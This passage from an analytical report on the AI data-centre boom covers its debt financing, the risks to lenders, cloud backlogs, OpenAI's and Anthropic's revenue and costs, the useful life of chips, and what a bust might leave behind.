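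Oracle has much less room to absorb losses. Its interest costs rose 55 percent in a year to $1.4 billion a quarter, and it depends on a few AI customers to fill the data centres it is borrowing to build. CoreWeave has even less room. Thoelcke reports that the company has $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, so it would owe more than it owns if its assets lost 5 percent of their value. Those assets include AI chips, which lose value every year.

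Developers that lease to hyperscalers could still lose their tenants, though they look safer because those tenants can pay. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers also own many data centres. If they needed less computing, they could move their work into those and give up leased sites when the contracts allowed. The landlord's lenders would then suffer before the hyperscaler did. If a developer has borrowed 80 percent of a building's cost, its lenders start to lose money once the building's value falls by more than 20 percent.

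Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-credit funds hold the riskier parts of this debt. An insurer might own Meta's bonds, Beignet's bonds and a share of a fund that lends to CoreWeave. All three could lose value if demand for AI computing fell short, even though they look like different investments. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November that secrecy can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

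Hepp estimates that in a severe downturn, AI-related shares could lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, while lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion. The lenders' losses would be between 6 and 13 percent of the roughly $1.1 trillion of AI debt he counts, a much smaller share than telecom lenders lost. His debt total may be too low, because the Federal Reserve now counts more than $1.1 trillion in public debt, before any private credit. Hepp also had to estimate the private-credit total and couldn't measure the vendor guarantees.

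He expects private-credit funds to take the first losses and pass them on to the pension funds, endowments and insurers that invest in them. Banks usually get paid before these funds do, but they could still lose money. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private-credit funds and power utilities.

Early in 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). In October, another of the bank's papers, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), found that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet deals were paying for a growing share of the spending. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it's too early to call the buildout a danger to the whole financial system.

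PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that long-term bonds like Hyperion's have reduced the risk of many data-centre loans falling due at once, although chips still lose value faster than their leases run out.

Many AI lenders are also less exposed to a sudden panic than Jay Cooke's bank was in 1873. Investors in a private-credit fund usually can't withdraw their money overnight, as his depositors could, so Hepp expects losses to emerge slowly, through failed refinancings and falling valuations. But the Federal Reserve reported in November that investors were withdrawing more money from business development companies, a type of private lending fund, than they were putting in, and that funds were limiting withdrawals. The withdrawals are partly due to concern about the funds' older loans to software companies, which AI may put out of business.

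## Can revenue cover the cost before the chips need replacing?

Revenue probably covers the yearly cost of the AI data centres already running. Covering the cost of the ones that companies have committed to for the next two years is much harder, because revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered much of that capacity, and OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns. Whether revenue can cover the cost also depends heavily on whether an AI chip earns good money for three years or six.

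### Hardly any capacity is idle

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 39 percent from a year earlier at AWS, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), a comparison based on company filings. Their combined revenue rose by about $39 billion, or 56 percent. All three said in October that they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers were signing up for it. AWS says it has sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

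Rental prices support these claims. Nvidia's H100 rented for $2.69 an hour in August and $3.28 a month later, according to the Korean article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough newer Nvidia chips were renting older ones instead.

Rental figures vary with how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 from actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Even the lower figure is above the $2.42 that Currie gave for early 2026. Newer chips also seem to have become more expensive to rent. The B200, which went on sale two years after the H100, rented for $6.75 an hour in early September. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts it at $9.52 in late November, though the two figures may not be fully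 comparable.

The shortage of computing capacity has added to Anthropic's costs. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter it needed more than it had booked, and buying computing at short notice cost it $5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

Judged by idle capacity, AI companies haven't overbuilt so far. In 2002, by contrast, most of the telecom carriers' fibre was unused and prices were collapsing.

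Today's shortage is weak evidence about 2028, though, because a data centre takes two to three years to build. *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* (Alderson) gives the example of a company that builds for 50-fold growth over three years and gets 40-fold. Even with a fairly good forecast, it has a quarter more capacity than it needs. Alderson thinks companies will choose to build too much anyway, because a shortage drives customers to rivals, while spare capacity gets used later. The point about spare capacity holds better for buildings than for chips, which lose value while they sit unused.

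Political opposition to data centres may limit the surplus. In November, American voters approved new bans or restrictions on them in at least 38 places, according to a Washington Post count cited in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis expects this opposition to restrict supply in 2028, because much of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction.

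### A $2 trillion order book

By early May 2026, Microsoft, Oracle, Google Cloud and AWS had a combined backlog of more than $2 trillion in contracted future revenue (Evans, *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2 Trillion*, 2026). The table, in billions of dollars, uses Cloud Wars' figures for the spring and Sean's for September.

| Company | Spring 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 638 | 638 (June figure) |
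| Microsoft | 627 | 677 |
| Google Cloud | 462 | 561 |
| AWS | 364 | 578 |
| Total | 2,091 | about 2,450 |

Microsoft's contracts have an average of 2.3 years left and AWS's have 6.1, while just over 55 percent of Google Cloud's backlog falls due within two years. A long contract helps a provider plan its capacity, but the provider gets paid in the later years only if the customer is still in business.

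In the spring, the news site The Information found that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion, according to Telecom Live's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*. A later tally of individual contracts, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), also found that the two companies dominate, with $730 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI and $672 billion by Anthropic. Microsoft, the next-largest buyer, has signed for only $71 billion.

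| Supplier | Contracts with the two companies | Share of the supplier's backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion, all OpenAI | 47% |
| Microsoft | about $295 billion, mostly OpenAI | 44% |
| AWS | $248 billion | 43% |
| Google Cloud | at least $121 billion, Anthropic | 22% |

Together, these shares come to about 40 percent of the four suppliers' backlog, slightly below The Information's figure of half. The shares are rough because AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, and some of that money may already have been paid or may not count as backlog.

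The two companies' contracts also differ in how firmly they bind the buyer. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including those three commitments. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of its $730 billion it could cancel.

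### Can the two largest customers pay?

Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs, while OpenAI's covers less than half of its costs. The table compares their third quarters, with Anthropic's figures from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and OpenAI's from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
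|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Operating costs | $17.5 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Share of costs that revenue covered | 97% | 43% |

Anthropic had taken in only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then returned to a loss because of the expensive short-notice computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public.

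Even so, Anthropic has committed to spending more than it can afford at its present size. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. If they fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The new forecast assumes its revenue will triple, from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. If it starts 2027 at that level, it would have to grow by about 12 percent every month to bring in $105 billion over the year, reaching around $190 billion by December. OpenAI has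 grown that fast before, including a jump of about 50 percent between the second and third quarters, but not in the past two months.

Investors know how much the suppliers depend on OpenAI. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had been circulating. Oracle's shares fell 6 percent that day and CoreWeave's fell 8 percent, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Much of the gap arose because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies in its revenue and OpenAI doesn't, and investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure to match Anthropic's method.

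If OpenAI defaulted tomorrow, Oracle could probably rent the capacity to someone else, perhaps Anthropic, which has been paying extra for anything it can get. The shortage gives suppliers some protection against a default. That protection would be weak in 2029 if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen short, since other customers would be cutting back too.

Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard, doubts that the demand is real. In *Dario Perkins on the AI capex debate* (2026), he argues that the surge in revenue comes mostly from hyperscalers investing in AI companies that spend the money on the hyperscalers' computers. He wrote this in May, and the third-quarter accounts allow a rough check. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion of revenue and $41 billion of operating costs, so their customers paid for about two-thirds of what they spent. Investors, including some suppliers,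 covered most of the rest. The customers' share may be smaller, because some of them are start-ups spending investors' money. Still, the circular funding Perkins describes seems to account for a minority of the spending.

### What $100 billion has to earn

Even a full data centre breaks even only if its revenue each year covers three costs:

**Revenue needed = yearly depreciation + operating costs + the return investors require**

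*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the same rule without the operating costs. In its model, a company keeps investing until it expects the last dollar of equipment to earn just enough each year to cover depreciation and the investors' return.

This example divides $100 billion of capex as Alphabet does, with $65 billion for servers and networking and $35 billion for buildings and power. The assumptions are that the buildings last 20 years, investors want a 10 percent return, and running the sites costs $6 billion a year. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion buys about 2.4 gigawatts. Electricity would cost about $1.7 billion a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, which leaves a little over $4 billion of the $6 billion for staff, repairs, software and taxes. The table shows the first full year in billions of dollars.

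| | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 23.4 | 14.8 | 12.6 |
| Operating costs | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Return at 10 percent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Revenue needed | 39.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The required return shrinks as investors recover the equipment's cost. Spreading the payments evenly, like a mortgage, would lower each total by $3 billion to $4 billion. Some investors want much more than 10 percent. Tunguz reports that loans secured on AI chips carry interest of about 14 percent, a rate that would add $4 billion.

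Halving the life of the chips from six years to three raises the revenue needed by 38 percent. A fall in rents hurts investors more. If the chips last five years and rents drop 30 percent, revenue falls from $30.8 billion to about $21.5 billion. That still covers depreciation and running costs, but it leaves investors less than $1 billion instead of the $10 billion they wanted.

About $600 billion of the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex is for AI. By the same arithmetic, that spending has to bring in about $185 billion a year if the chips last five years, or about $237 billion if they last three. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud are taking in about $157 billion a year more than they were 12 months ago, so the target is ambitious but not absurd. Some of that $157 billion comes from ordinary cloud services, but it also excludes the advertising revenue from Meta's data centres and some of Alphabet's.

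### Why optimists and sceptics disagree

Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service today. They find that revenue must grow by 64 percent a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

For every $100 that AI data centres cost a year today, they bring in $143 of revenue. Their yearly cost is on course to nearly quadruple in two years, to about $385, and revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year to match it. If revenue grew by 56 percent a year instead, as the three big clouds' did in the past year, it would cover about 90 percent of the cost. At 40 percent growth, it would cover 73 percent. AI revenue is probably growing faster than cloud revenue as a whole, so 64 percent is within reach. Companies can also still cancel some chip orders, as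 Warren and Gildea point out.

The economist Storm argues that the $5 trillion of data centres planned for 2026 to 2030 won't pay off, because revenue will grow too slowly and the cost of running AI models will rise faster than revenue.

Storm is judging data centres that mostly don't exist yet, so he, Warren and Gildea could all be right. If chips last five years and the older equipment has partly paid for itself, $5 trillion of data centres would need roughly $1.4 trillion of revenue a year by the end of 2030. The three clouds and Oracle's cloud business now take in about $470 billion a year. Adding $1.4 trillion to that in four years would take growth of about 41 percent a year. That's slower than they're growing today, but few businesses of this size have ever grown that fast for that long.

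The latest accounts give mixed support to his claim about costs. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Those figures imply that its costs grew by only about 25 percent. Anthropic's costs grew by 65 percent and its revenue by 47 percent. Without the donation charge, its costs and revenue grew at about the same rate.

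The 143 percent figure also depends on whether revenue funded by investors is included. If OpenAI and Anthropic supply half of infrastructure revenue, and investors pay for a third of what those two spend, then a sixth of the revenue comes from investors. Excluding it lowers the figure to 119 percent. Chip life matters even more. If Warren and Gildea assumed that chips last six years and they actually last three, the figure would fall from 143 percent to about 104. With both changes it would be 86 percent, and the data centres now in service would be losing money.

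Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest only what they expect to earn back, and calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the capex expected in 2027. This is a good way to find out what the companies must believe, but it can't show whether they are right. The same method would have implied a bright future for fibre companies in 1999.

### How long does a chip last?

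Most hyperscalers lengthened the official lives of their servers in the years before the boom or early in it. The table shows their policies as of 2025.

| Company | Life of servers in the accounts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Up from 4 in fiscal 2023 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Up from 5 in fiscal 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Up from 5 in 2025 |
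| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Down from 6 in 2025 for the first group |

Assuming a longer useful life for servers raises reported profit without bringing in any cash. Amazon shortened its estimate, saying that AI was making technology change faster. Meta, which was buying similar equipment, lengthened its estimate in the same month.

The investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that the technology companies were inflating their profits by overstating how long AI chips last. FactSet forecasts $380 billion of spending on computing equipment this year, which implies depreciation of $63 billion a year over six years, or $127 billion a year over three.

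Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, even shorter than it would have to be for Burry to be right, because the chips wear out under heavy use and better ones soon replace them. But customers are still renting H100s four years after the chip's release, and in September they were paying about half as much for one as for a B200.

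An H100 draws 700 watts, so a year of electricity for the chip costs about $500, or perhaps $1,000 with cooling and its share of the server's power. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, an owner who rents it out 80 percent of the time takes in about $19,000 a year. The rent could fall by 90 percent and still pay for the electricity, so an owner has good reason to keep an old chip running for as long as it works.

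A chip that is still running isn't necessarily earning what its owner planned, which Burry's critics sometimes overlook. Rent that covers only the electricity won't repay a $40,000 chip. In a glut, owners would keep old chips running at very low rents, as the carriers did with their fibre.

The shortage also partly explains the high rents for old chips. Customers rent H100s because they can't get enough new chips, and Anthropic is spending heavily on dedicated data centres so it can stop buying at short notice. Once new chips are easy to get, their efficiency will matter more. Alderson estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, a five-year-old chip needs more than five times as much electricity as a new one to do the same work.

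Electricity is a small part of the bill, but computing per watt matters when a site already uses all the power the grid will supply. The owner of a 100-megawatt site at that limit can sell five times as much computing by replacing five-year-old chips with new ones, and might scrap working chips to do it. If power stays scarce, chips could become obsolete sooner, even while old ones still rent for good prices elsewhere.

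A three-year lifespan looks too pessimistic for chips in use today. Six years is plausible while the shortage lasts, but nobody has tested it in a weak market because the large AI clusters are too new. Lenders have accepted that risk too. Tunguz notes that the market for loans secured on chips depends on the chips holding their value for four to six years.

### What would a bust leave behind?

Kshirsagar argues that an AI bust may leave less behind than the railway and telecom busts did, because so much of the money goes into things that don't last.

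| Asset | Useful life |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 1 to 3 years (Kshirsagar), 5 to 6 in most company accounts |
| Data-centre buildings and equipment | 7 to 40 years (Alphabet) |
| Power connections | Decades |
| Optical fibre | 25 years or more |
| Railway track | 40 years or more |
| Power stations | 40 to 50 years |

In the earlier example, $65 billion of the $100 billion goes into equipment that would be worth little after six years. The buildings and power equipment would have 14 of their 20 years left, or about $25 billion of their original cost. By contrast, a railway that went bankrupt in 1873 left track that trains could use for another generation.

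AI's disadvantage is smaller when compared with the telecoms boom, where much of the money also went into electronics that soon became outdated. But the carriers' fibre could lie unused for ten years until someone needed it, while chips would be outdated by then.

Idle fibre was useless to most people because their home connections were too slow to fill it, whereas anyone with a program to run can use a cheap chip the same day. An AI bust would probably give society a few years of very cheap computing, followed by a stock of buildings. The benefit would depend on what people did with the computing and whether they could start quickly. Kshirsagar predicts that two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless" to a newcomer after a bust in 2027. A bust would certainly lower their price, but that prediction seems too strong, since companies were queuing for the H100 when it was four years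 old.

The power connection may be the most valuable thing left. Power infrastructure is only about 5 percent of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, but a new connection can take years to get, and the restrictions voters passed in November make approved sites scarcer. Rike and Buchanan expect owners of existing sites with power to be able to charge more. Reusing the buildings takes some work, since the B200 needs liquid cooling and many older data centres were designed for air cooling.

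Trained models that a company has already published for anyone to download would also survive its collapse. Kshirsagar thinks these open models could be the AI boom's version of leftover fibre. They cost nothing to copy, though running them still takes chips.

His second argument is that the hyperscalers could keep most of the gains from AI. A cloud company can see which AI products are growing and sell a competing one, whereas a railway charged by weight and distance and couldn't open a rival farm when wheat did well. This is a real danger, but competition has worked against it so far. For example, Anthropic's customers received $600 million in price cuts and discounts.

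### Cheap assets and their new owners

Utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply after a crash, according to *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026). These investors are used to earning modest returns over decades, so power equipment and buildings with long leases suit them better than chips do.

Kshirsagar thinks only the hyperscalers have enough cash to keep replacing chips after a crash, so they would end up owning even more of the industry. Earlier busts also concentrated ownership. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage, and a handful of carriers owned most of the country's broadband network a few years after the telecom crash.

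Sales like these would hurt owners who had never been in trouble. Someone who buys that $100 billion of data centres for $30 billion needs 70 percent less money to cover depreciation and earn the same rate of return. With five-year chips, the new owner breaks even on about $13.4 billion of revenue a year instead of $30.8 billion, and can charge less than half the old rent. Owners who paid full price then have to match the lower rent or lose customers.

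The shareholders of OpenAI, Oracle and CoreWeave would probably lose money first, followed by lenders to developers and the holders of chip-backed debt. Nvidia and Broadcom would lose orders. The four largest hyperscalers would probably survive and buy some of the failed companies' assets, but the chips they already own would also lose value.

Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose* advises data-centre investors to look less at announcements of new capacity and more at how fully companies use their existing capacity, how much of the spending is funded by debt, and whether customers can cancel their contracts.
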